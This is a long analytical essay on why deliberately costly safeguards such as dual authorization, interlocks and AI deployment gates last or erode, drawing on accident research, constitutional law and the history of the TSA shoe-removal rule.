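# Why Deliberately Inefficient Safety Constraints Survive or Get Dismantled

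## What a deliberately inefficient safeguard is

Dual authorization is a computer-security control that lets certain commands run only after two authorised people approve them. Without it, an administrator with the right password could delete an organisation's backups alone in seconds. With it, the system holds the command until a colleague also approves it, which may take a minute, or until the next morning if the colleague has gone home. According to G5 Cybersecurity's copy of *NIST SP 800-53*, the US government's catalogue of security controls, the purpose is to reduce insider threats, the danger that someone with legitimate access will misuse it.

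A deliberately inefficient safeguard is a rule or device that adds cost, delay or duplication on purpose, because that friction provides the protection. Some have lasted for decades, while others have disappeared because someone with authority withdrew them or the people subject to them found a way around them. Why some last and others don't has long mattered to engineers, auditors and constitutional lawyers, and it now matters to AI companies, which place similar conditions on the release of their own models.

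### Friction that does the work

*Desirable Inefficiency* (2018), by law professor Paul Ohm and computer scientist Jonathan Frankle, examines digital systems whose designers made them slower or more laborious than necessary. The passcode on a phone is a familiar example. After one wrong entry, the phone makes the user wait a fraction of a second, and after several it refuses new attempts for many seconds or minutes. An owner who mistypes gets in on the second or third try and hardly notices the delay. A thief trying all ten thousand four-digit codes would need just under three hours at one guess a second, and about a week at one guess a minute.

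A waiting period is a fixed delay before a permitted action may go ahead, whatever the result of other checks. The stock exchange IEX imposes one by sending every message to and from the exchange through thirty-eight miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, which adds 350 microseconds. Some high-speed traders profit by spotting one piece of a large order on one exchange and reaching the other exchanges before the remaining pieces do. The delay gives those pieces time to arrive first.

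Ohm and Frankle define a desirably inefficient system in terms of two problems. Success on the basic problem can be measured mechanically, for example by whether messages get through and how fast. Deciding what counts as success on the enhanced problem, such as whether trading is fair, takes human judgement. Such a system uses more time, energy or space than the basic problem requires in order to solve the enhanced one. A large car that burns extra fuel to carry extra cargo does not qualify, because fuel and cargo are both measured mechanically and the buyer has only traded one for the other.

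Economists object that the coil is an efficient way to run a fair exchange, and that the puzzle disappears once the goal is stated properly. This is hard to fault as a point about vocabulary, but the pairing is still useful for thinking about survival, because a manager who measures only the basic problem will see the safeguard as pure loss. The requirement of human judgement is too narrow for safeguards outside computing. A device that deliberately stops a factory press clearly belongs in the same family, even though crushed hands can simply be counted.

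A simpler test is to imagine the burden gone and ask whether the protection remains. A carelessly written program that sorts a list slowly is waste, and nobody loses anything when someone speeds it up. A form that staff fill in three times and nobody reads is red tape, which guards against nothing even if the organisation insists on it. A motorcycle helmet does protect, but its weight is only a side effect, since a weightless helmet of the same strength would protect just as well. The phone's wait is different because without it the thief can guess freely.

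Real safeguards tend to combine inefficiency that provides protection with inefficiency that is only a side effect. In the backup example, the need for a second person's judgement provides the protection, while the hours until that person returns to work are a side effect that an on-call rota would remove without harm. A reformer who promises to streamline a safeguard may be cutting either kind, and outsiders can't always tell which.

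A deliberate purpose also doesn't guarantee that a safeguard works. In the early 1990s, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making a computer solve a small puzzle before sending each email. The work would be trivial for someone who sends a few dozen messages a day but prohibitive for a spammer who sends thousands a minute. Ohm and Frankle count the scheme among their examples, but they also point to a 2004 critique by Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton, *"Proof of Work" Proves Not to Work*.

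### Brandeis on friction

The idea is much older than computing. An 1876 statute required the US president to obtain the Senate's consent before dismissing certain postmasters. Woodrow Wilson dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without asking the Senate, and the Supreme Court sided with the president. Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting in *Myers v. United States* (1926), wrote that the Constitutional Convention of 1787 adopted the separation of powers "not to promote efficiency but to preclude the exercise of arbitrary power." He considered friction between the branches inevitable and saw it as the means of saving the people from autocracy. This safeguard follows the same reasoning as one that divides an act between two people, but divides it between two institutions.

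Brandeis also thought that critics had exaggerated the drawbacks of requiring the Senate's consent to a removal. A president could suspend an official at once and name a temporary replacement, and needed the Senate's consent for a permanent successor anyway, so requiring consent to the removal itself added little delay. Brandeis weighed that small delay against the protection of an official's reputation and pay from arbitrary action. Until the Civil Service Act of 1883, the Senate's consent was also the only curb on the abuses of the spoils system, in which government jobs went to political supporters.

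The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this view of removals in June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it reaffirmed *Myers* and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, a regulatory agency, from dismissal without cause. The majority held that this protection violated the separation of powers. Quoting Alexander Hamilton, the Court argued that putting several people in charge of the executive tends to hide faults and destroy responsibility, whereas with one president the public knows whom to blame. The same objection applies outside constitutional law to any act that needs two signatures, since each signer may rely on the other.

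### Four kinds of safeguard

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in an action, as with the paired keys for launching nuclear missiles. It blocks an error or a crime by one person acting alone, but it takes up a second qualified person's time and slows urgent responses.

Separation of duties splits a process so that no one person can start, approve and record the same transaction. This stops a clerk from inventing a supplier, paying it and hiding the payment in the accounts. It also requires more staff and handovers, which is a heavy burden in an office of three people.

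An interlock is a device that physically or electronically blocks an action until a safety condition is met. For example, it can keep a press from closing while its guard is open. It slows production because the machine also stops for an experienced operator who only needs to clear a jam.

A deployment gate is a condition that an AI developer must meet before it releases a model, uses it internally or trains it further. It blocks the use of a model whose dangers nobody has yet measured or contained. The delay puts the developer at a disadvantage when competitors are releasing models.

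In AI companies' safety policies, a gate often depends on a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Part of a gate's delay is a side effect in the sense described above, because the gate would still hold back a model that failed the tests even if the tests took no time.

The number of people or steps is a poor guide to how much protection any of these safeguards gives. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry for *two-person control* requires at least two authorised people to keep material under continuous surveillance and control. Each must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures and must know the security requirements, so a second person's presence alone is not enough. Two competent people may also conspire, so G5 Cybersecurity's text advises organisations to consider rotating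 the duty.

Engineers use the term defence in depth for several layers of protection designed so that one failure does not cause an accident. These layers are weaker than they look if two of them can fail for the same reason, which is called a common-cause failure. For example, two approvers who read the same misleading screen may well make the same mistake.

### Legibility

A safeguard is legible when an outsider can easily check whether people are following it and whether it has been removed. Legibility helps a safeguard's defenders. If two named people must approve a deletion, an auditor can look for both names, and staff will notice if the second approval box disappears from the screen. An informal habit of looking over a colleague's work, however, can lapse without anyone deciding that it should.

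Visibility helps opponents too, because a visible safeguard's drawbacks are usually easier to count than its benefits. A log will show how many hours commands spent waiting for approval, but not the deletion that a resentful employee never attempted. Ohm and Frankle observe that basic problems are easy to quantify and enhanced problems usually are not. This puts a safeguard's defenders at a disadvantage in any argument about budgets. IEX can point to its coil of cable as proof that it treats traders fairly, but high-frequency traders cite the same coil as proof that it does not.

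The Tenure of Office Act of 1867, which required the Senate's consent before a president could dismiss most officials, survived two repeal attempts before it was repealed in 1887. Brandeis recounts that its sponsors recommended it as a rule "for all Administrations and for all time". When the House of Representatives tried to repeal it two years after it passed, the senators most active in civil service reform resisted because they could see exactly what they would lose. Opponents tried again in 1872. Factors other than legibility also influenced the outcome. Congress had passed the act during a fight with President Andrew Johnson, and the quarrel over whether it should cover cabinet members obscured its value as a check on patronage.

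Legibility also has limits, because a log with two names proves that two people clicked a button but not that the second one read the request.

### Five ways a safeguard ends

The organisation could repeal the backup rule by formally withdrawing it, so that one password is enough again. A court can produce the same result by striking a rule down. In 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the clause that protected federal trade commissioners, without any vote in Congress.

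An exemption leaves the rule in force but excuses some people or cases from it. An organisation might let an administrator act alone in an emergency. There is a safety argument for this, and under G5 Cybersecurity's text, organisations weigh the risk of dual authorization when an immediate response is necessary. The more often staff declare emergencies, the less protection the rule provides.

Reinterpretation narrows what a safeguard covers without changing its wording. The catalogue entry on dual authorization leaves a blank in which each organisation lists the commands that require it. Managers could decide that overwriting a backup does not count as deleting it. The Court narrowed *Humphrey's Executor* in a similar way long before overruling it. The decision rested on the premise that the Federal Trade Commission exercised no part of the executive power. In later cases the Court classed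 more and more functions as executive. It acknowledged in 1988 that the commission's powers would by then count as executive, at least to some degree, and in 2020 it refused to extend the precedent to new situations.

Bypass means defeating a safeguard in practice while it remains formally in force. An administrator who borrows a colleague's password and approves the deletion twice has bypassed the rule. A bypass need not be secret. Wilson dismissed Myers openly while the statute requiring the Senate's consent was still in force.

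A safeguard is hollowed out when its form remains but the checking becomes perfunctory. For example, a colleague still approves every request but has stopped reading them. Nobody has broken a rule that an auditor could name, and the log looks the same as it did when the colleague read the requests.

Repeal leaves a public record, and a written exemption usually leaves some trace, but a safeguard that has been bypassed or hollowed out can still produce paperwork that looks like full compliance. Measuring survival by counting the rules still in force will therefore overstate how many safeguards still work.

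### Four explanations

There are four competing explanations for why some safeguards last, and more than one may be true of the same case. On the erosion view, pressure to save time and money wears down burdensome safeguards by default. This happens through drift, the gradual movement of everyday practice towards danger by many small, locally sensible savings. On the political view, a safeguard lasts when the people who could remove it expect that doing so would lose them votes, bring lawsuits or damage their reputation. On a more sceptical view, many safeguards are removed because their protection wasn't worth the burden they imposed. On the design view, a safeguard lasts when its design keeps the incentive to defeat small, meaning that a user gains little by working without the safeguard.

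## The view that costly safeguards erode by default

A safety check may take two minutes every time someone performs it, while the accident it guards against may be years away or may never come. The erosion view starts from this imbalance. If this view is right, burdensome safeguards are ordinarily lost, and the ones that last need explaining.

### Three boundaries and two pressures

The best-known version of this view is in Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). Rasmussen had worked on industrial risk for decades at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark and had come to doubt that lists of human errors could explain large accidents.

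His model represents the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Work that crosses the boundary of economic failure costs more than the organisation can afford, and work that crosses the boundary of unacceptable workload is more than the staff can bear. Once work crosses the boundary of acceptable performance, an ordinary slip can cause an accident. People can vary how they work within these limits because no instructions cover every detail of a job. Workers almost never follow rules to the letter, and civil servants can deliberately disrupt their office by doing so.

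Inside the space, people experiment with how they work, such as by changing the order of two tasks or leaving out a step on a busy day. Rasmussen compared these variations to the random movement of molecules in a gas. On their own, they would not move the work in any particular direction. But managers favour the variations that save money, which moves the work away from economic failure, and workers keep the ones that save effort, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures move the work towards the one boundary where there is no opposing pressure, and it will "very likely" migrate there. People who cross that boundary get a fright and retreat if the crossing is reversible; otherwise, there is an accident.

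Both pressures work against a deliberately inefficient safeguard. An operator who bypasses a machine guard to clear jams faster behaves as the model predicts, and so does an AI company that shortens its tests because of a rival's upcoming release.

Widening a safety margin may not help. Drivers whose cars had anti-lock brakes adapted their driving in ways that offset the benefit, and Rasmussen expected workers to use up extra margins in the same way. Safety campaigns counter the pressure for efficiency, but only while someone keeps running them. Rasmussen preferred to show people where the danger begins and let them practise near it, because excessive margins "are likely to deteriorate in unpredictable ways under pressure". This is a problem for anyone who defends friction as a safeguard, because it suggests that a margin whose purpose nobody can see will be among the first to erode.

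### Why redundant defences hide their own decay

Rasmussen's earlier paper, *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, called it a "fallacy" to expect defence in depth to make a single lapse harmless without special precautions by managers. People survive driving through Paris in the rush hour because their mistakes show at once and they can correct them. In a plant with several layers of protection, a technician who leaves a backup pump disconnected sees no effect, because the other layers still work. The longer the fault stays in place, the more likely another fault is to coincide with it. He therefore thought that finding such hidden faults sooner would improve safety more than making them rarer.

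Redundancy also means that nobody can judge a shortcut's safety in isolation. Skipping a step may be deadly only when other people's precautions fail, and the person skipping it usually has no way to tell whether those precautions are holding.

Rasmussen's main illustration is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987 after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. His diagram of the causes has two main branches, the ship's stability and the docking procedure. Equipment added by a shipyard, overloaded trucks and too many passengers had made the ship less stable. Managers had also transferred it to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, and the crew worked under time pressure with unsafe rules of thumb. The people responsible for ship design, harbours, cargo, passengers, schedules and sailing were each trying to save time or money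 in their own area. An investigator can map all the causes afterwards, but each of these people could see only some of them at the time. Rasmussen argued that if one of them had acted differently, something else would very likely have set off the accident later.

That last claim is difficult to test, and part of the Zeebrugge record fits the model poorly. In a review of accident theories, the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF notes that the company's managers had turned down several requests for a bridge alarm to stop the ship from leaving with its doors open, even though a sister ship had already sailed that way. They knew the danger and had a remedy, so it is fair to say that they took the risk deliberately. SINTEF contrasts them with the captains in Wagenaar and Groeneweg's 1987 study of 57 accidents at sea, only one of whom had knowingly chosen a dangerous course over a safer one.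 Unnoticed drift describes people close to the hazard better than it describes managers ashore, who are not in physical danger and may have changed jobs before an accident happens.

### What a year of skipped checks teaches

A small calculation shows why experience is a poor guide. Suppose a crew performs a task 1,250 times a year and makes an error once in every 1,000 tasks. A colleague checks each task, and an automatic alarm catches 90% of the errors that get past the colleague. If the crew drops the colleague's check, one error in ten gets past the alarm, so skipping the check causes an accident once in 10,000 tasks on average, or once every eight years.

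Each task has a 0.9999 chance of passing without an accident, so the chance that all 1,250 tasks in a year without checks do is 0.9999^1,250, or about 88%. If each check would have taken two minutes, the crew has also saved nearly 42 hours. There is a 71% chance that the crew has made at least one error during the year, and the alarm probably caught it, which looks like proof that the alarm is enough.

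The crew has learned almost nothing from a year without an accident. Someone who began the year thinking it equally likely that skipping the check was harmless or that it caused one accident in 10,000 tasks should end the year still putting the probability of harm at 47%. Even if the true rate were one accident in about 400 tasks, one crew in twenty would get through the year without one.

Twenty such crews would perform 25,000 tasks in total, and the chance that none of them has an accident is only about 8%. A regulator with all the crews' records could therefore detect a danger that no single crew can see, provided that someone recorded the skipped checks.

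The danger can also grow even if the crew changes nothing. If another department neglects the alarm until it catches only half of all errors, accidents become five times as likely, and the chance of a year without one falls to 54%. The crew would have no reason to bring the check back.

SINTEF describes a related idea, Scott Snook's theory of "practical drift" (2000). Designers write rules for the critical moments when every part of an organisation depends closely on the others. On most days the parts can work fairly independently, so the rules seem needlessly strict. Each group then settles into habits that suit its own work and do no harm until a critical moment arrives.

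### How organisations come to accept a danger

Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* traces this kind of erosion through the maintenance history of the MD-80 airliner. Part of the aircraft's tail moves up and down on a jackscrew, a threaded rod that wears out without grease. In the mid-1960s the manufacturer recommended greasing this type of assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval was 700 hours by 1985, then 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996 it became eight months with no limit on flight hours, which came to about 2,550 hours at Alaska Airlines. Overall, the interval grew roughly eightfold, though no single step after 1985 lengthened it by more than about 60%. In 2000 the assembly on Alaska Airlines Flight 261 failed, and the aircraft crashed into the Pacific.

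Most of this was documented and approved. Committees of regulators, manufacturers and airlines shaped the maintenance guidance, and each change modestly extended an interval that had seemed to work. The interval between inspections for thread wear also grew, from 2,500 hours to about 9,550. Mechanics didn't have to record the wear they measured, so nobody could have noticed a trend. Maintenance had also fallen behind even the relaxed schedule. The recovered jackscrew showed no sign of adequate greasing at the previous service, and it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. Dekker blames an imbalance in feedback, since an airline can immediately measure what a longer interval saves but not how much it reduces safety. The case also shows that a rule can drift even when anyone can look it up, because people compared each new interval with the previous one and not with the original.

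In *System Effects*, the sociologist Vaughan describes a similar process at NASA, which she calls the normalisation of deviance. An organisation sees a departure from expected performance, decides that it is tolerable, and treats it as normal when it recurs. The problem was damage to the O-rings that sealed the booster rockets' joints before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, and foam debris striking the shuttle before the loss of *Columbia* in 2003. Nobody hid either problem. When a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none, engineers believed that they had fixed the cause. Some incidents happened in such unusual circumstances that a repeat seemed unlikely, while others happened so often that they seemed normal for the shuttle. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the shuttle was safe to fly.

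NASA had a safeguard against this, a four-tier review before each launch in which engineers were supposed to challenge one another's assessments. But the senior reviewers depended on the project teams for their information. Each tier passed the teams' conclusion upwards, and the review ratified it. Because people had followed every rule, they were convinced that they had done everything possible.

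The reforms after *Challenger* fared little better. A presidential commission called for a safety office with independent funding and direct authority over safety across the agency. NASA created the office without that authority, and safety staff at its centres still depended for funding on the activities they oversaw. Other changes took effect but were later undone, partly because of budget decisions by the White House and Congress. But Vaughan also reports that NASA always stopped flying to repair a clear threat to the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, despite the same schedule pressure. That pressure prevailed where the danger was ambiguous, which is a narrower claim than that it wears down every costly precaution.

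### Why prevention earns no credit

Managers can also mistake the loss of a precaution for an improvement. Repenning and Sterman's *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001) presents a feedback model of how this happens, drawing on more than a dozen case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil. In the model, output depends on how many hours people work and how much each hour produces, which is the capability of the process. Maintenance and training increase capability, while wear and neglect reduce it.

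When output falls short, a manager can press people to work harder, which helps immediately, or improve the process, which may take months or years to help. Once people can't work longer hours, extra pressure makes them take time from maintenance. Output rises at first because they spend that time on production and the machines deteriorate slowly. The paper calls this interval a "grace period". When it ends, breakdowns increase and output falls short again, so the manager applies more pressure, which leaves even less time for maintenance. The paper calls this cycle the capability trap. In its simulation of a hypothetical plant, output rises at first and then sinks below its starting point.

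The manager is unlikely to work out what happened. Suppose the plant needs six more productive hours a week from each worker. Workers find two by cutting breaks and idle time, and four by skipping maintenance and training. The manager sees a gain of six hours and concludes that people had been slacking, but the true gain from extra effort is only a third of that. Workers reinforce the mistake when they hide their shortcuts. Promotion goes to those who rescue projects in trouble, and a remark by an engineer at a car company became the article's title, "Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened." Rasmussen had made the same point about safety departments, which have nothing to show for their success and so are the first to suffer when money is short.

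Organizations can escape this trap. In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the best companies in its industry, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. A team turned the feedback model into a game that let employees experience years of decline in a few hours. In the plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while in 23 comparable plants that had not, they rose by 7%. At a BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, a similar programme raised maintenance costs by 30% in its first six months, but pumps there eventually ran for 58 months between failures instead of 12. The plants that joined may have had better managers to begin with, but the results still suggest that decline can be reversed.

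But safeguards against rare accidents are more vulnerable than maintenance. When a plant neglects a pump, the pump soon breaks down and the plant loses money, so its managers have a chance to learn. A check that prevents one accident in 10,000 tasks may never benefit the people who perform it. Company-wide job cuts limited the expansion of even the Du Pont programme, which was then saving more than $350 million a year in maintenance costs.

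### Beyond the accident reports

Much of this evidence comes from organisations that had a disaster, which is a serious weakness. If workers practically never follow rules to the letter, as Rasmussen says, an investigator will find broken rules and small savings in any organisation that has had an accident. These findings prove little unless similar organisations without accidents had fewer of them, and the accounts of Zeebrugge, NASA and Alaska Airlines include no such comparison. The model is also hard to refute, because its supporters can attribute the loss of a safeguard to the pressure for efficiency and the survival of one to some opposing pressure that nobody has measured.

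*The Emperor has no clothes* (2022), a position paper, makes a broader complaint about the "New View" of safety, the school of thought with which Dekker is associated. It argues that no published, peer-reviewed evidence shows whether any of the school's propositions are valid. On the narrower question of whether adherence to routines decays, however, there is some evidence that doesn't start from accidents.

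The best evidence comes from drug manufacturing. *Decay, shock, and renewal* (Anand, Gray and Siemsen, 2012) used records of repeated inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration to track how well plants around the world kept to their quality routines. Decay was widespread even though, according to the Illinois News Bureau, product quality is critical in this industry and regulation is strict. Inspections halted the decay, and plants differed significantly in how much they declined. The study relies on what inspectors noticed, so it may miss lapses that plants fixed before inspectors arrived. It also measures adherence to routines, not harm to patients. Still, it supports the core of the erosion view while showing that the rate of decay depends on things people can change.

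Measuring the migration has proved harder. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, points out that the original diagram doesn't specify what to measure, in what units, or where the boundaries lie. His test case is software that retries failed requests. A retry can make the request succeed, as happened 667 times on the third attempt in his eight recorded runs. But retries also add work, so engineers limit the share of attempts that may be retries. In two of the runs, retries made up 16.67% of attempts, far below a limit of 50%. The share had just fallen to that level in one run and risen to it in the other, which a single reading would not show. When he lowered the limit to 20%, the software was much closer to the limit, although its behavior hadn't changed.

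This separates a change in the work from a change in the limit, a distinction people lost sight of as the jackscrew intervals grew. But Krasnovsky's limits were administrative settings, and he has not yet shown that crossing them leads to a service failure. He also doesn't measure the organisational pressures that are supposed to drive drift.

The clearest counterexample comes from nuclear power. SINTEF recounts a 1998 study in which Mathilde Bourrier compared how maintenance workers at French and American plants treated written procedures. At one French plant, workers quietly adjusted the procedures and passed on their own tolerances in personal notebooks, which managers knew little about. At two American plants, Diablo Canyon and North Anna, workers followed the rules strictly and asked for help or a new work order whenever a procedure didn't fit.

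Bourrier attributed the difference to how easily workers could get a procedure revised, rather than to national character. The French workers could not reach anyone with the authority to revise one, so they had to depart from it to finish the job. At Diablo Canyon the engineers who updated procedures were available to the maintenance staff, and at North Anna the foremen had the authority and the time to start a revision themselves. Strict compliance had not severely hurt the American plants' output, since they were available to generate power more of the time than the French one. But the large staff that supported compliance at Diablo Canyon made its operating costs very high, and SINTEF considers such abundant staffing out of reach for most industries. Rasmussen's model explains why an organisation would be tempted to cut the engineers who updated procedures, but not why Diablo Canyon kept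 paying for them.

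## The view that safeguards last when removing them has a political price

The political view tries to explain puzzles like Diablo Canyon by what would happen to the people who could remove a safeguard. On this view, they will leave it in place if removing it would harm them too much personally, however well or badly the safeguard works.

### Blame and credit

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. He traced this to voters' negativity bias, their tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward subjects off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass decisions to others or switch to the popular side.

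An official who abolishes a safety check saves many people a little time but gets little credit for it. If a disaster follows that the check might have stopped, everyone will blame the official. Keeping the check is safer for the official, because people rarely blame anyone in particular for the time they lose to an old rule.

Repenning and Sterman also found that prevention earns no credit, but in the factories they studied this led managers to neglect maintenance. The two findings are compatible because people need to know who is responsible before they can blame them. It is much easier to identify the minister who abolished a rule at a press conference than the worker whose skipped hour of maintenance led to a breakdown. Fear of blame should therefore protect a clearly defined safeguard from repeal, but do much less to stop people from weakening it in practice.

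Voters may not punish officials for removing safeguards. Wenzelburger (2014), in *Blame avoidance, electoral punishment and the perceptions of risk*, cites findings that voters do not systematically punish governments that cut welfare benefits. Officials may still keep a safeguard because they fear punishment, and few want to test whether that fear is justified. In that case, the safeguard's survival depends on what officials believe about voters, and a confident official may be able to remove it with little political damage.

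### Groups with something to lose

A safeguard that outlasts many officials probably needs people who keep defending it, though fear of blame may explain why one official hesitates to remove it. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik asked why some highly praised American reforms endure while politicians quietly reverse or erode others. His six cases were taxes, farm subsidies, airline deregulation, emissions trading, welfare and government purchasing. Kelman (2008) explains in *How to sustain reforms* that such reforms serve the general public, have no powerful interest groups behind them and often run against politicians' incentives. Many safeguards against rare disasters are in the same position, since each person they protect gains too little to campaign for them.

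Patashnik argues that lasting reforms break up the old network of agencies and interest groups around a policy and change who has a stake in it. Until 1978, for example, a federal board decided which US airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Congress phased out those controls and then abolished the board, which left no agency to restore them. Airlines bought aircraft and built route networks for an open market, and they would have lost much of that investment if the controls had returned. Such groups can help a reform last even if they did not support it at the start, as long as they have since arranged their business around it. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that his main lesson was "the political battle doesn't end when laws are enacted".

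None of his six cases is a safety check, so applying his finding to safeguards is an argument by analogy. The US rule that air passengers take off their shoes at security is a useful test of both ideas, because it was burdensome, unpopular and of doubtful value, yet lasted almost nineteen years.

### How the shoes came off

On 22 December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks, Richard Reid boarded a flight from Paris to Miami with explosives hidden in his shoes. He tried to light them with matches, but passengers and crew overpowered him. According to a timeline from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening in the United States, the aviation regulator ordered random shoe inspections the next day. Airlines and the TSA also asked passengers to take off their shoes voluntarily (Yamat, 2026, *Nearly 25 years after 9/11, here's how terrorist attacks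 transformed airport security*).

The TSA made shoe removal compulsory in August 2006, after British authorities announced that they had foiled a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives hidden in drinks bottles. A week earlier, according to a column in The Dispatch, the TSA was still telling travellers that they didn't need to take their shoes off. The agency also banned nearly all liquids from the cabin, but relaxed that ban within seven weeks to allow small containers. This sequence fits Weaver's theory, because while the public was frightened, officials had little to lose by adding a precaution, even one against a different weapon.

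### What the rule cost and what it prevented

The same column, from August 2025, estimates the cost by assuming that people removed their shoes on 900 million trips a year and that the rule added 5 to 10 minutes to each. At the midpoint of 7.5 minutes, travellers lost 112.5 million hours in 2024. That loss was worth $5.3 billion if an hour is valued at American workers' average compensation of $47.20, or $3.4 billion if it is valued as leisure at about $30. The average of these two figures, multiplied by 19 years, is about $83 billion.

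The assumed delay is probably much too long. The columnist based it partly on the average of 7 minutes that travellers save with PreCheck, the TSA's faster screening programme. But PreCheck members also use a separate line, keep their coats and belts on and leave laptops in their bags, so the shoe rule can account for only part of the difference. If the rule added one minute to each trip, the same method would put its cost at about $580 million a year, or $11 billion over 19 years.

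Nobody knows how many attacks the rule prevented, so nobody can say whether even the smaller sum was too much. Suppose losing an airliner costs $10 billion in lives, property and lost travel. At $580 million a year, the rule pays for itself if it prevents one such loss every 17 years. On the columnist's estimate, it would have to prevent one about every two years and four months.

Critics doubted the benefit of the shoe-removal rule long before it ended. RAND's *The Unmentionable Costs of Airline Security* (2011) listed shoe removal among the measures that deserved scrutiny for savings. In an analysis reported by Creighton (2017), Mark Stewart, an engineering professor, and John Mueller, a national security expert, called spending on shoe and belt removal "extremely questionable." They estimated that airport security as a whole had already cut the risk of attack by 98%, which left little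 risk for any further measure to reduce. That figure comes from a model, however, and nobody can check it by counting the attacks that security prevented.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, coined the term "security theater" for measures that look protective but do little. He told Rahmanan (2026), in *An ode to America's most useless federal agency*, that the most important improvements since 2001 were reinforced cockpit doors and passengers who know they must fight back. He had also argued that if screeners search shoes, attackers will hide the bomb somewhere else. On Christmas Day 2009, a man tried to detonate explosives hidden in his underwear on a flight to Detroit.

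The rule's rarity abroad also counts against it. Reason, a libertarian magazine, could find only a handful of countries that copied it, and Israel was not among them. But Israel may have been able to do without the rule because its other security measures were stronger. A former head of the TSA estimated that Israel spends about ten times as much per passenger, and its security staff tend to be much better trained.

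Jeffrey Price, a professor of aviation, told Rahmanan that critics ask for impossible proof, because attacks that screening deters leave no trace. He pointed to universal screening, which began in January 1973. Hijackings of US carriers fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973. Rahmanan cautions that screening alone can't explain the whole drop. Even if it could, the figures would support screening in general but wouldn't show whether screening shoes helps.

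### The passengers who kept their shoes on

The TSA excused some travellers from the rule well before dropping it. Children aged 12 and under and passengers aged 75 and over could keep their shoes on, according to AARP's *TSA Ends Nearly 20-Year Checkpoint Shoes-Off Mandate*. PreCheck had a much larger effect. The agency launched it in October 2011 as a first step towards matching screening to each passenger's risk, according to Albert, Nikolaev and colleagues (2020) in *A review of risk-based security and its impact on TSA PreCheck*. Membership costs about $78 for five years, according to Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025), or about $2 a trip for someone who flies seven or eight times a year. By 2024 some 20 million people had joined.

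Stewart and Mueller also assessed PreCheck, in a study that Schneier summarised in *Security Analysis of TSA PreCheck*. In their model, sending half of all passengers through the faster lanes reduced the risk of a bombing by a further 0.02% to 0.06%, but increased it by about 0.1% under the worst assumptions. Passengers, airlines and the TSA all saved time or money. Stewart and Mueller assumed that the agency can pick out low-risk passengers, so their results don't show that everyone could safely keep their shoes on.

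The exemption probably helped the rule survive. Frequent flyers had the most to gain from repeal, but they could pay $78 to avoid the rule. Everyone else lost only a few minutes on an occasional trip, which is rarely enough to make anyone campaign for repeal.

PreCheck also created the kind of group that Patashnik's theory calls for, because members had paid partly for relief from a rule that still applied to other people. When the rule ended, Jeffries, a former TSA official, told Fortune (2025) that the effect on enrolment was "the million-dollar question". But members had little at stake, because they kept their shorter line and other privileges. None of the travellers interviewed in Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025) wanted the old rule back, although one said she would accept its return if security required it.

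### What changed in 2025

Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, ended the shoes-off rule nationwide on 8 July 2025. Some airports had already stopped enforcing it, and at LaGuardia in New York a screener shouted at a traveller who began to take off their shoes. TSA's *DHS to End 'Shoes-Off' Travel Policy* (2025) promised better hospitality and shorter waits. Noem said the TSA now had the necessary technology and several layers of screening. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), she cited a pilot programme as proof that the equipment was good enough, and added that officers could still ask some travellers to remove their shoes. The administration also wanted faster screening before the football World Cup and the 2028 Olympics.

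Noem needed only a press conference to end the rule, so an earlier secretary could presumably have done the same. The rule's long life therefore cannot be explained by the argument in the Dispatch column that agencies find it hard to withdraw regulations because they must repeat the slow public consultation that created them.

The public evidence against the rule had changed little. Janet Napolitano, one of Noem's predecessors, had predicted in 2011 that it would disappear "in the months and years ahead", and critics were already making most of the same arguments. The pilot programme was new, but later tests suggested there was reason to keep the rule. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a classified audit in which undercover investigators tried to get simulated weapons and explosives past airport screeners. The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, asked whether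 the technology could detect threats in footwear well enough to support the new policy.

The technological explanation is also doubtful. According to the Dispatch column, the TSA had not widely installed new equipment for screening shoes. A letter from Senator Tammy Duckworth, excerpted by Capitol Releases, cites the watchdog's reported finding that certain full-body scanners "can't scan shoes". IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning* reports that the department disputes the watchdog's claims. The details that might settle the matter are classified.

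That leaves the political risk, which had probably fallen. Reid's attempt had happened more than 23 years earlier, and millions of PreCheck members had kept their shoes on at checkpoints for over a decade. Noem evidently expected credit, since she predicted that most Americans would be "very excited". Her appeal to technology may have mattered politically even if it was mistaken, because an official who can point to new equipment has a defense if something goes wrong.

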